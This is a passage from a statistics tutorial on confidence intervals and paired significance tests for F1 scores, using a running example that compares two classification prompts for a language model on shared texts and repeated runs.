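Anglin tested the percentile bootstrap and the version with added counts under conditions close to the running example. The simulated populations had 10% positives, and true precision and recall each took six values from 0.50 to 0.95, for 36 combinations. For each combination and sample size, from 30 to 500 texts, she drew 1,000 samples and counted how often the interval contained the population's F1.

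With 30 to 100 texts (three to ten positives), the percentile bootstrap's coverage rarely reached even 0.90. With 100 to 300 texts, it was often still below 0.95. The version with added counts almost always had coverage of 0.95.

Much of the failure comes from samples in which the model makes no errors. In Anglin's simulations of a single proportion, the percentile bootstrap had a coverage of 0.38 when the true recall was 0.95 and the set had ten positives. The model finds all ten in 60% of such samples (0.95 to the power of 10), and the interval then shrinks to the single value 1, which excludes the true recall. BCa did better than the percentile method for proportions, but it was still unreliable below 50 cases at a true value of 0.90 and below 75 cases at 0.95.

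Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. They drew 100 sets of true probabilities, simulated 200 test sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and computed intervals for F1 at many confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. The bootstrap intervals consistently contained the true F1 less often than their stated confidence level, while the Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as stated.

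The second half of that result is open to objection because the simulated truths came from Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1), which is also the Bayesian method's prior. Credible intervals always have the right coverage on average when the truths come from the prior, so the method was bound to do well in this simulation. The prior also poorly describes rare-class problems. On average it makes half of the texts positive, and only about 3% of its populations have 10% positives or fewer. Its average F1 is 0.45, and only one population in nine has an F1 above 0.8.

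Bowyer and colleagues also tested their method on true values that did not follow its assumed prior. For the accuracy of one model, they drew true values concentrated near 0.5, 0.83 or 0.17 while the method still assumed a uniform prior. The credible intervals were too wide, which is a conservative error, and the excess width shrank as the data grew. In the other settings, the intervals generally did no worse than the standard formulas. The paper describes these tests as covering every setting, but its appendix includes them only for accuracies and comparisons of accuracies, not for F1.

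For F1, a short calculation gives an interval's coverage, the probability that it contains the true value. A test set with 12 relevant texts, like the small set, has only 13 possible counts of true positives, from 0 to 12. One can compute the interval for each count, check whether it contains the true F1, and add up the binomial probabilities of the counts for which it does. This calculation treats the true F1 as fixed and puts no prior on it.

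| True F1 | Delta method | Wilson through J | Dirichlet posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The Dirichlet posterior keeps its coverage for middling and good prompts but loses some for an excellent one, where the pull towards 0.5 is strongest. So the objection is correct about the simulation but hardly weakens the method. The Wilson interval's coverage also varies, because with 12 texts, one more or one fewer true positive moves the interval a long way. The delta method fails badly at an F1 of 0.95, where 30% of samples contain no errors. The percentile bootstrap fails on those same samples, so its coverage at that F1 can't exceed 0.70.

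All these simulations assume that texts fall into the four groups with fixed probabilities. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, started from real classifiers instead. They took 19 trained models on each of 12 image classification tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each model's raw outputs, and drew 10,000 samples from it at each of several sizes. BCa had better coverage than the percentile bootstrap for F1 when samples were small, but the percentile bootstrap was the most robust across all measures. Class imbalance was the usual cause of coverage failures. At 50 images, every coverage failure of the percentile bootstrap for accuracy occurred on an imbalanced dataset.

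They also found that coverage improves more slowly for macro averages than for micro averages. Accuracy needed about 50 images to reach a coverage of 0.94, and balanced accuracy needed three times as many. Macro F1 showed the same pattern, so a macro F1 that includes a rare class calls for the same caution as the F1 of that class.

Even with a large test set, the delta interval's coverage can be too low if the classifier finds almost no positives. Yuan and Jiang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining*, drew test sets of 3,333 sea snails and predicted which snails had exactly six growth rings. One classifier had a true F0.5 (a relative of F1 that gives precision more weight) of only 0.065. The delta interval's coverage was 0.90 for that score but 0.95 for the same classifier's accuracy. Their "blurring correction" adds a little variance, as if the counts had been changed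 slightly at random before computing the score, and it raised coverage to 0.97. The correction suits large samples with a score near zero but does not help when positives are few. For the small set above, it would give an interval from 0.14 to 1.03.

### Several texts by one author

The coverage of all these intervals falls when the texts come in groups. Anglin measured this for intervals on a single proportion, such as recall. She simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each and a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average but did better on some people's writing than on others'. Each sample had 5 to 50 people and averaged either 3 or 30 texts per person.

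With about 30 texts per person, the ordinary Agresti-Coull interval contained the true value only about 65% of the time. The hierarchical bootstrap draws people with replacement, then draws texts with replacement from each person drawn. With 20 people and a small-sample correction, which adds one imaginary person with one success and one failure, its intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time. The cluster bootstrap, which keeps all the texts of each person drawn, reached only 91.7% with the same correction. With about three texts per person, the corrected cluster bootstrap was accurate, and the hierarchical bootstrap gave wider intervals than necessary.

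The other repair replaces the number of texts in the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula with the number of texts divided by the design effect and multiplied by (1.96/t)². Here t is the critical value of the t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. The t adjustment is needed because a few people give only a rough estimate of how much people differ. At 20 people, this interval's coverage was also 0.947, compared with 0.930 without the t adjustment.

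Anglin describes a version of the hierarchical bootstrap for F1, in which the imaginary person contributes one text to each of the four groups, but tested the method in simulations only for a single proportion. The formula can also be applied to F1 through J, but this has not been tested either. In the previous section's example of ten writers, the design effect of 4.2 reduces the 65 relevant texts to an effective 15.4, and the t adjustment reduces that to 11.6. This widens the Wilson interval for F1 from 0.51–0.74 to 0.36–0.84.

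When there is a choice, it is better to label a few texts from each of many people than many texts from each of a few. For 400 texts with moderately similar results within each person, Anglin calculates a margin of ±0.043 with 10 texts per person and ±0.093 with 50.

### Choosing a method

With 50 or more positives and at least about ten errors, all the methods agree to within about two points, so the choice hardly matters. Between ten and 50 positives, the delta method and the percentile bootstrap understate the uncertainty, especially when F1 is high. Wilson through J, the Dirichlet posterior and the bootstrap with added counts are all reasonable, and Wilson through J needs only a calculator.

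With fewer than ten positives, Wilson through J is the best default because it lowers a high score less than the added counts do. Clopper-Pearson on J guarantees coverage of at least 0.95, for readers who need that, and gives 0.26 to 0.84 for the small set. An interval that wide mostly means the test set is too small.

Two situations need a different method. For macro F1 or for texts in groups, a bootstrap with added counts is the most practical choice. If the developer deliberately added positives to the test set, the number of positives reflects that decision and not the population. For such sets, *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) uses separate beta distributions for recall and for the share of negatives labelled correctly. *Classifier uncertainty* (2020) also gives prevalence its own distribution, so the analyst can compute the score for the prevalence expected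 in use. This is awkward with a single Dirichlet distribution over the four groups.

### Two overlapping intervals

The Wilson method gives prompt B's F1 of 0.680 an interval from 0.567 to 0.776, which overlaps most of prompt A's interval, 0.514 to 0.735. This overlap does not settle whether the prompts differ, just as overlapping intervals did not settle the comparison between *PaperCritic*'s model and Claude Opus 5.

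Suppose first that the developer had tested the two prompts on separate sets of texts, each with a standard error of 0.056. The intervals would overlap until the scores were 3.92 standard errors apart, or 22 points. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of one score, so the difference would already be significant at 2.77 standard errors, or 16 points. Between 16 and 22 points, the intervals overlap although the difference is significant. Yuan and Jiang compare classifiers by looking for gaps between intervals, which they widen to cover several measures at once. A gap between such intervals is good evidence of a difference, but an overlap doesn't rule one out.

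The overlap is even less informative in the running example because both prompts labelled the same texts. Lam and colleagues point out that an interval for a difference measured on one test set must allow for the dependence between the two scores. Much of the noise from individual texts cancels in the difference, so its standard error may be well below the value implied by the separate intervals. If the standard error of prompt B's 0.049 lead were 0.02, the interval for the lead would run from 0.010 to 0.088 and exclude zero, even though the two separate intervals would overlap exactly as they do now.

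## Testing two prompts on the same items

Two separate F1 scores do not show whether the prompts succeed and fail on the same texts. To find out, the developer has to line up their answers text by text. With one run per prompt, the running example looks like this:

| | Both prompts say "positive" | Only A does | Only B does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 positive texts | 26 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
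| 450 negative texts | 9 | 6 | 5 | 430 |

The row totals match the earlier counts, with A finding 26 + 4 = 30 positives and B finding 26 + 7 = 33. The prompts disagree on only 22 of the 500 texts, 11 positives and 11 negatives. These discordant items contain nearly all the evidence about which prompt is better. In the earlier example of run noise, two runs of prompt A would disagree on about 25 texts.

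Readers can't reconstruct this table from the two sets of counts that papers usually publish. A's 30 true positives and B's 33 could overlap on anywhere from 13 to 30 texts. To let others test a difference between prompts, a paper should therefore publish each prompt's answer to every text.

### The standard error of the lead

If the prompts had labelled separate sets of texts, the variances of their scores would add up. The standard error of the lead would be √(0.058² + 0.054²), or 0.079. On shared texts, some of the luck affects both scores and cancels. Influence values give the correct figure. For each text, subtract its influence value under A from its influence value under B, then square the results, add them up and take the square root. In points, the sum is:

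| Texts | Number | Effect of one text on B's lead | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only B finds | 7 | +1.32 | 12.3 |
| Positives only A finds | 4 | −1.48 | 8.7 |
| Negatives only A flags | 6 | +0.66 | 2.7 |
| Negatives only B flags | 5 | −0.70 | 2.5 |
| Positives both find | 26 | −0.12 | 0.4 |
| Positives both miss and negatives both flag | 22 | −0.04 | 0.0 |
| Negatives neither flags | 430 | 0 | 0 |

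The variance is 26.5 squared points, 99% of it from the 22 discordant texts, so the standard error is 5.1 points, or 0.051. B's lead of 0.049 is 0.95 standard errors, giving a p-value of 0.34. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.052 to +0.150, so the data are compatible with B being anywhere from 5 points worse to 15 points better.

Pairing still greatly reduces the number of texts needed. To get a standard error of 0.051 from separate test sets, the developer would need about 1,200 texts for each prompt, instead of 500 texts shared by both.

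The size of the benefit depends on the correlation r between the two scores:

SE(lead) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

In the example, r is 0.58. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, measured correlations between systems that find grammatical relations in sentences, such as subjects and objects. The median correlation between the recall scores of two different techniques was 0.38 over ten comparisons. For variants of a single technique, the correlation was positive in all 40 comparisons and at least 0.50 in 37 of them. Two prompts for the same model are more like variants of one technique, so 0.58 is plausible. Even if r were 0.80, the standard error of B's lead would be 0.036 and the lead would not be significant.

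Ignoring the pairing usually makes a real difference harder to detect. In one of Yeh's comparisons, two methods had precisions of 49% and 64%. A chi-squared test, which treats the two sets of results as independent, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20. A test that accounted for the pairing gave a p-value below 0.04.

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *Beyond Exact Match*, report a similar case for prompts. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the brand, colour, size and material of products. A prompt with worked examples had an F1 of 0.639, with an interval from 0.614 to 0.663, and a prompt with a formal output schema had 0.615, with an interval from 0.592 to 0.639. Treating these as independent scores gives a p-value of about 0.17, but the paired test gave 0.0031. (These were the best and worst of four prompts, and choosing the most extreme pair makes any p-value look smaller than it should.)

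### The permutation test

The calculation with 0.95 standard errors assumes that the lead is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when it depends on 22 texts. The permutation test, also called the randomization test, does without that assumption. It asks how often chance alone would give so large a lead if it made no difference which prompt an answer came from:

1. Compute the observed lead, 0.049.
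2. Toss a fair coin for each text. On heads, swap the two prompts' answers to that text. On tails, leave them as they are.
3. Recompute both F1 scores from the full set of answers, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and count how often the difference is at least 0.049 in either direction.
5. Add 1 to the count, add 1 to the number of repetitions, and divide. The result is the two-sided p-value.

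The test works for F1, even though F1 is a ratio and not an average, because it recomputes F1 each time. Yeh recommends it for precision and F-scores for this reason. In his version, the test shuffles only the answers that one method gave and the other did not, since shuffling shared answers cannot affect the difference. *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023) uses the same version to compare ways of labelling medical text. With yes-or-no labels, this version is equivalent to the procedure above, because swapping two identical answers changes nothing.

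Adding 1 in step 5 counts the observed arrangement as one of the possible ones and prevents a p-value of zero. Yeh adds the 1, as do Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, which uses 10,000 random swaps. Dwivedi and Soni's formula omits it. Adding 1 makes a negligible difference at p = 0.38 but matters for very small p-values, because 10,000 swaps cannot justify reporting a p-value much below 0.0001.

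The p-value from random swapping also varies slightly from run to run. With 10,000 repetitions, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002, so a result of 0.049 might become 0.051 on the next run. More repetitions reduce this error but don't add information about the prompts.

### An exact p-value

There are 2 to the power of 500 ways to swap or keep the answers to 500 texts, far too many to list. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022), in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, found a way to get the exact p-value without listing them. For a difference in accuracy, their algorithm tracks the number of extra correct answers that one system has over the other:

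1. Before any text, the total is 0 with probability 1.
2. Add the first text. If only one system answered it correctly, the total becomes +1 or −1 with probability one half each. Otherwise it stays at 0.
3. Add each further text in the same way. Many different swap patterns lead to the same total, so the algorithm merges them and stores one probability per total.
4. After the last text, add up the probabilities of all totals at least as extreme as the observed one.

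The merging in step 3 keeps the computation small, because 500 texts have at most 1,001 possible totals. A faster version combines the texts in halves using the fast Fourier transform. On 10,000 sentences, it took about 0.1 seconds, a tenth of the time taken by 20,000 random swaps.

Zmigrod and colleagues write F1 as TP / (TP + ½ × errors), so they need to track the true positives and errors of each system, four totals in all. The computing time then grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of texts, which is impractical for large test sets.

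With yes-or-no labels, however, the calculation becomes small enough for a spreadsheet. Swapping never changes the combined number of true positives or false alarms, so two counts describe every outcome. One is x, the number of the 11 discordant positives that B receives, and the other is y, the number of the 11 discordant false alarms that B receives. Both range from 0 to 11, and each behaves like the number of heads in 11 coin tosses. That gives a table of 12 by 12 cells, and in each cell:

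F1 of B = 2(26 + x) / (85 + x + y)

F1 of A = 2(37 − x) / (107 − x − y)

The probability of a cell is the number of ways to choose x of 11 positives, times the number of ways to choose y of 11 false alarms, divided by 2²². A few of the 144 cells are:

| x | y | F1 of A | F1 of B | B's lead | Probability | Counts towards p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.632 | 0.680 | +0.049 | 3.6% | Yes (the observed result) |
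| 4 | 6 | 0.680 | 0.632 | −0.049 | 3.6% | Yes (its mirror image) |
| 6 | 3 | 0.633 | 0.681 | +0.048 | 1.8% | No |
| 5 | 6 | 0.667 | 0.646 | −0.021 | 5.1% | No |
| 10 | 2 | 0.568 | 0.742 | +0.174 | 0.01% | Yes |

The cells that count add up to a two-sided p-value of 0.38. If prompt labels made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. With these 22 discordant texts, B would have needed a lead of at least 10.5 points for significance at the 0.05 level. Software has to include differences equal to the observed one, because counting only larger differences would give a p-value of 0.31.

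### What the permutation test assumes

Zmigrod and colleagues state the null hypothesis as independence between a system's outputs and the label identifying the system, so knowing which system gave an answer doesn't help predict the answer. For two prompts, A and B, and yes-or-no labels, this means that a positive that only A finds is as likely to appear in the sample as one that only B finds, and a negative that only A flags is as likely to appear as one that only B flags. The prompts therefore have the same recall and the same false-alarm rate.

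Two prompts with equal recall and equal false-alarm rates have equal F1, but prompts can also have equal F1 when those rates differ. The prompt from an earlier section with 35 true positives and 26 false alarms has an F1 of 0.631, almost the same as A's. Suppose it flags every text that A flags, plus 5 more positives and 11 more negatives. The permutation test on F1 gives a p-value of 1.0, since no swap produces a smaller gap. A test on the number of flagged texts gives a p-value of 0.00003, because the second prompt flags all 16 texts on which the two disagree. The null hypothesis is clearly false, but a test that uses F1 can't detect that.

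Dwivedi and Soni write their null hypothesis as equal F1 and then test it by swapping labels, which is common practice. This is usually a good approximation. In the running example, the lead has a standard deviation of 5.2 points over the random swaps, almost the same as the 5.1 points from influence values. The approximation gets worse when the two prompts behave very differently. Suppose one prompt finds 20 of 50 positives with no false alarms, while the other finds all 50 but also flags 75 negatives. Both have an F1 of 0.571. The lead's standard deviation is about 7.6 points over the random swaps, but would be about 8.4 across new samples. A test at the 0.05 level would then declare a difference in roughly 8% of samples, although the true F1 scores are equal.

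A developer can test directly whether two prompts have equal F1 by using the paired standard error, which does not assume equal recall. Hsu and colleagues also describe a test of whether one classifier's F1 equals a given benchmark. That test is not suitable for comparing B with A's score of 0.632, because it would treat A's score as exact and ignore the pairing.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the texts that exactly one prompt gets right. Prompt A alone is right on 9 texts (4 positives that B misses and 5 negatives that B wrongly flags), and prompt B alone is right on 13. If the prompts were equally accurate, these 22 texts would split like 22 coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 9 would occur with probability 0.52.

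The result is larger than the permutation test's 0.38 because McNemar's test compares accuracy, in which a missed positive and a false alarm count equally. Finding one more positive raises F1 about twice as much as avoiding one false alarm. If a new prompt found five more positives than prompt A and raised five more false alarms, its F1 would rise from 0.632 to 0.667, but its accuracy would be unchanged and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 1.0.

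*Appendix - Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks* (Dror and Reichart, 2018) lists valid tests for many measures used in natural language processing (NLP). For F-scores, it lists the bootstrap and the permutation test but no parametric test (one that assumes a known distribution). It pairs McNemar's test with the table of true and false positives and negatives, but one prompt's four counts are not enough to run the test, which depends on where the two prompts disagree.

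McNemar's test does suit a comparison of recall alone, because recall is an average over the positives. Yeh compares recall with the sign test, which works the same way. Of the 11 positives that only one prompt finds, B finds 7, which gives a p-value of 0.55.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, show how far tests of accuracy and of F1 can diverge. They compared two ways of training language models to classify patents, using McNemar's test and a bootstrap interval for the difference in micro F1. On a dataset where each patent has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, and the two results agree reasonably well. McNemar's p-value was 0.243, and the interval ran from −1.0 to +5.0 points, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19. On a dataset where a patent can have several labels, McNemar's p-value was 0.510, but the interval ran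 from −0.3 to +4.7 points, which corresponds to about 0.08. Neither result is significant, but McNemar's test alone would make the evidence for a difference in F1 seem much weaker than it is.

### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap works like the bootstrap for a single score, except that it keeps both prompts' answers to each drawn text together and computes B's lead for each redraw. The standard error of the lead is again about 0.051.

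Researchers turn these redraws into a verdict in several ways, which do not all agree:

| Rule | Result for prompt B's lead |
|---|---|
| Check whether the 95% interval excludes zero | It does not (about −5 to +15 points) |
| Take the share of redraws in which B does not lead, and double it | p ≈ 0.35 |
| Subtract the average lead from every redraw, then count those at least 0.049 from zero | p ≈ 0.35 |
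| Count the redraws with a gap of at least 0.049, without subtracting anything | p ≈ 0.53 |

The last rule is a mistake. Redraws scatter around the observed lead, not around zero, so about half of them show a lead at least as large as the observed one. The p-value can therefore hardly fall below 0.5, however strong the evidence. The permutation test counts differences without a shift because they are already centred on zero, which makes the mistake easy to make. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) adds to the confusion by saying only that the two p-values are calculated in a similar manner.

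Yousefiramandi and Cooney use the interval rule, with 10,000 redraws. So does *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*, a study of eye images. It sensibly matches the test to the measure, using McNemar's test for accuracy and the paired bootstrap for macro F1.

Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026) report bootstrap p-values in *EURO-5K* without giving the rule used to calculate them. They trained models to find sentences in EU law that require someone to report to an authority, and tested them on 788 sentences, 263 of them positive. A Llama model led by 0.8 F1 points with p = 0.082. Under the usual rules, that p-value would imply a standard error of about half a point for the lead, although Llama's F1 alone had a bootstrap standard deviation of 1.9 points. A standard error that small would require a correlation of about 0.97 between the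 two models' scores, yet the language models agreed only moderately with the older type of model on which sentences to extract. The p-value is probably too small, but readers can't check it without knowing the rule. A paper that uses the paired bootstrap should state in one sentence how it calculated p-values from the bootstrap samples.

### Wilcoxon and t-tests

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also compares two systems item by item. It ranks the items by the size of the difference between the two scores and compares the ranks of the items that favour each system. It can't be used with F1, because F1 is calculated over a set of texts. For a single text, F1 would be 1 for a true positive, 0 for an error and undefined for a true negative. If the test is applied instead to whether each answer is correct, all discordant texts differ by the same amount and share one rank, so it reduces to the sign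 test, which here is McNemar's test.

Researchers who use the Wilcoxon test with F1 therefore apply it to F1 scores from several runs, folds or datasets. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models*, a study of antibody classification, uses it as the default test, reports F1 among its measures and repeats each experiment five times. Five pairs of scores would be too few to reach the usual 0.05 significance level, because the exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 for five pairs, even if one prompt wins every time. The study of eye images avoids the Wilcoxon test on its five folds because the test would have very little power.

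The paired t-test compares averages, and Yeh notes that it works for recall but not directly for precision or F1. Researchers commonly assume that F-scores are not normally distributed, according to Dror and colleagues, who think the question needs more study. A t-test is possible once F1 is rewritten as an average. In the example, a paired t-test on the per-item influence values gives the same 0.95 standard errors as before. This test is a large-sample approximation, and the number of discordant texts limits its accuracy.

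Dror and colleagues surveyed papers from a leading 2017 NLP conference, where F-scores were the most common measure. Of the 180 papers with experiments, 63 reported a significance test, but only 42 of those named the test. Six of the 42 used an unsuitable one, such as a t-test for a measure that is not an average.

How much the choice matters is clearest in information retrieval, the study of search engines. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, compared two search systems on 50 topics. The systems had an average precision, a measure of how well the results are ranked, of 0.258 and 0.206. Five tests of this one difference gave:

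| Test | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Paired bootstrap | 0.0107 |
| Permutation test | 0.0138 |
| Paired t-test | 0.0153 |
| Wilcoxon test | 0.0560 |
| Sign test | 0.3222 |

The pattern held across thousands of pairs of systems. P-values from the first three tests typically differed by about 0.01, while those from the Wilcoxon and sign tests differed from the permutation test's by about 0.15 and 0.26. Smucker and colleagues explain that the Wilcoxon and sign tests are permutation tests of ranks and numbers of wins, not the measure being reported. They advise researchers to test the measure they report, and recommend the permutation test.

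That advice also applies to F1, but the first three tests may not agree as closely. Every search topic has a score between 0 and 1, so nearly all 50 topics contribute to the comparison. In a prompt comparison, most texts contribute nothing, and the number of discordant texts can be very small. Smucker and colleagues also found that the bootstrap gave slightly smaller p-values than the other two tests, a bias that gets worse when few texts differ.

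### The smallest possible p-value

The permutation test and McNemar's test cannot give a small p-value when few texts are discordant. With n of them, the most extreme outcome is that all favour the same prompt. Chance produces that with probability 1/2ⁿ for each prompt, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. For McNemar's test, the consequences are:

| Discordant texts | Smallest possible p-value | Least uneven split with p at or below 0.05 |
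|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | None |
| 5 | 0.063 | None |
| 6 | 0.031 | 6 to 0 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 8 to 0 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 9 to 1 |
| 15 | 0.00006 | 12 to 3 |
| 22 | 0.0000005 | 17 to 5 |

Five discordant texts can never give a significant result at the 0.05 level, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.063, whatever the size of the test set. Six can give one only if they all favour the same prompt. With F1, the smallest possible p-values are the same, but the split needed for significance depends on how many of the discordant texts are positives, since those count for more.

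B's net lead over A is too small to be significant in one run. B finds three more positives and raises one fewer false alarm. In the most favourable case for B, the two prompts agree on every other text, which leaves four discordant texts and an exact p-value of 0.125.

B's lead would have been significant under the approximate methods. In that most favourable case, the paired standard error is 0.0248, and B's lead is 1.97 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.049. The paired bootstrap also wrongly gives a significant result. All four discordant texts favour B, so B's lead can vanish only in resamples that contain none of them, which happens 1.8% of the time. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5%, so its lower end is above zero. Dror and colleagues advise against the bootstrap for small test sets because it assumes that the sample resembles the population. The number of discordant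 texts is a better guide to whether a test set is small than the total number of texts. With fewer than about ten discordant texts, the developer should use the exact permutation test.

All these tests treat each discordant text as a separate coin toss. Yeh notes that five independent tosses all land on a given side with probability 1/32, but that this becomes more likely when the tosses are positively correlated. If the 7 positives that only B finds came from two writers whose style B happens to handle better, they would be closer to two pieces of evidence than to seven. The remedy is to swap all of a writer's answers together, with one coin toss per writer. Similarly, when Marcuzzi and colleagues ask a test question twice with the answer options in different orders, they swap both versions together. Dwivedi and Soni swap each extracted attribute separately, although the model gives a product's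 four attributes in a single answer, so their p-values may be too small. Swapping by writer also raises the smallest possible p-value. If all 22 discordant texts came from five writers, it would again be 0.063.

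## Tests that use several runs per item

Suppose the developer runs each prompt 25 times on the same 500 texts, and B's average F1 is again 4.9 points higher than A's. Each prompt now has 12,500 answers and 25 F1 scores, but the test set still has only 50 positive cases. The p-value depends heavily on which of these numbers the significance test uses as the sample size.

### Treating the runs as the sample

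The most common analysis is a t-test or a rank test on the 25 F1 scores from each prompt. If B's run noise is the same as A's, the difference between two averages of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 1.05 points, a fifth of the 5.2 points for two single runs. A lead of 4.9 points is then 4.7 standard errors, so the p-value is far below 0.001.

As in the earlier example with twenty runs, this result applies only to these 500 texts, because every run used the same 50 positives. With enough runs, almost any difference on a fixed test set becomes significant, even if it comes from two or three unusual texts.

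Two versions of the example show what the t-test misses. In both, A behaves as in the earlier section on run noise. It always finds 20 positives, finds another 20 in half the runs, never finds the last 10, and flags 30 negatives in half the runs. In an average run, B finds three more positives than A and raises one fewer false alarm, but the source of the extra positives differs between the two versions.

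| | Gain spread over 20 texts | Gain from three texts |
|---|---|---|
| How B finds more positives | Finds each of A's 20 uncertain positives in 65% of runs instead of 50% | Always finds three positives that A never finds |
| Average lead | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Standard error from run noise alone | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Lead divided by that standard error | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Standard error from run noise and item noise | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
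| Lead divided by that standard error | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| p-value for texts like these | 0.0001 | 0.06 |

(The ratio is 4.8 instead of 4.7 because B's run noise is slightly lower than A's here.) A t-test on the 50 scores can't distinguish the two versions, but comparing the individual answers can. In the version on the right, another sample of 500 texts might contain none like those three.

This error also produces false positives. Suppose two prompts were equally good in the population but differed on individual texts as much as in the right-hand column. A t-test on 25 runs of each prompt would give a significant result on more than 40% of test sets, and with 100 runs of each, on nearly 70%.

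### Testing a single run

Running each prompt once and testing the difference item by item, without accounting for run noise, is the opposite error, but it often does no harm. If the model draws its answer to each text independently, run noise creates discordant items, which the permutation test from the previous section already allows for. Two runs of the same prompt would then differ significantly only about 5% of the time.

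The one-run test fails when something affects a whole run at once, such as a randomly chosen set of worked examples or an update to the model. Suppose the choice of examples adds variation to a run's F1 with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two runs of prompt A with different examples would then have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, but the test allows for only about 5.2. The test would find a significant difference between A and itself about 13% of the time.

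Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how serious this problem can be when each run is a newly trained model. They trained the same neural network 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, such as finding names or events in sentences, changing only the random numbers. They then assigned half of the models to one "approach" and half to another, so both approaches were the same. For each pair of models, they ran a bootstrap test on the difference in F1 at the 0.05 level, which should have found a significant difference in about 5% of pairs.

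| Task | One model from each side | Best of 50 models from each side | Average of 25 models from each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% |
| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% |

The other three tasks gave similar results. On the ACE event task, two models from the same approach differed by as much as 9.04 points of F1. The bootstrap test was sound, since the two trained models often did differ in quality, but it was a mistake to conclude from this that one approach was better.

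The second column is for the common practice of training many models and submitting the one with the best score on a separate development set. This helped little because the development score predicted the test score poorly, with a rank correlation between −0.02 and 0.42 depending on the task.

Reimers and Gurevych recommend training each approach several times and comparing the two sets of scores. The last column shows the false-positive rate of a t-test on 25 scores from each side, and a Wilcoxon test did equally well. But these tests treat the runs as the sample, so they can detect a difference that exists only on one particular test set, even when two approaches are equally good overall. Comparing an approach with itself can't reveal this problem, because identical approaches have the same expected score on every test set. Reimers and Gurevych acknowledge that an approach may be superior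 on one dataset and not on others.

Its percentages don't carry over directly to prompts, because rerunning a prompt changes much less than retraining a network. Changing a prompt's worked examples is a closer comparison. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) asked language models whether a given part of a software design fulfils a given requirement, and measured F2, which is like F1 but gives recall more weight. For one model, they drew five random sets of four worked examples and ran the prompt five times with each set. The average F2 ranged from 0.49 to 0.60 between sets, while the standard deviation between runs with the same set was at most 0.02, so five runs with only one set would have made the score look very stable.

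### Swapping each text's whole bundle of runs

The permutation test from the previous section needs only one change to handle several runs. A text's 25 answers from one prompt stay together as a bundle:

1. Decide how to turn several runs into one F1 score, for example by adding up the counts over all runs. Compute B's lead.
2. Toss one coin for each text. On heads, swap A's whole bundle of answers to that text with B's. On tails, leave both bundles in place.
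3. Recompute the lead, repeat many times, and calculate the p-value as before.

Each repetition uses 500 coin tosses, regardless of the number of runs. This test gives a p-value of about 0.07 in the version where B's gain comes from three texts and about 0.0005 in the version with 20 texts.

Swapping each of the 12,500 pairs of answers independently would repeat the error of treating runs as the sample. The test would count each of the three decisive texts as 25 separate pieces of evidence, and the p-value would drop from 0.07 to about 0.00002.

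Counting discordant items is less informative with many runs. After 25 runs, nearly every borderline text will have slightly different totals under the two prompts, such as 13 positive answers against 12, so more than 40 texts may differ even if only three matter to the lead. Listing the texts with the largest differences between the two totals shows how many texts the lead depends on.

The test assumes that each text's two bundles are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, so both prompts should have the same number of runs. If A has five runs and B has ten, B's bundles are less noisy, and swapping them with A's is not strictly valid. The developer can drop B's extra runs or use the bootstrap.

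### Redrawing texts and runs

The two-level bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the lead:

1. Draw 500 texts with replacement, using the same texts for both prompts.
2. For each drawn text, draw 25 of A's 25 answers with replacement, and do the same for B.
3. Compute both F1 scores and B's lead.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the leads.

This interval is somewhat too wide for an average over runs. The answers to each text drawn in step 1 already contain run noise, and step 2 adds it again. In the version with three decisive texts, the two-level standard error is 7% too large with 25 runs and 17% too large with five. Skipping step 2 and keeping all the answers to each drawn text removes the excess.

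The second level is useful when the final system will send only one request per text. In step 2, the developer then draws one answer per text instead of 25. In the three-text version, this raises the standard error of the lead from 2.6 points to 5.7, which is the uncertainty of comparing one new run of each prompt on new texts.

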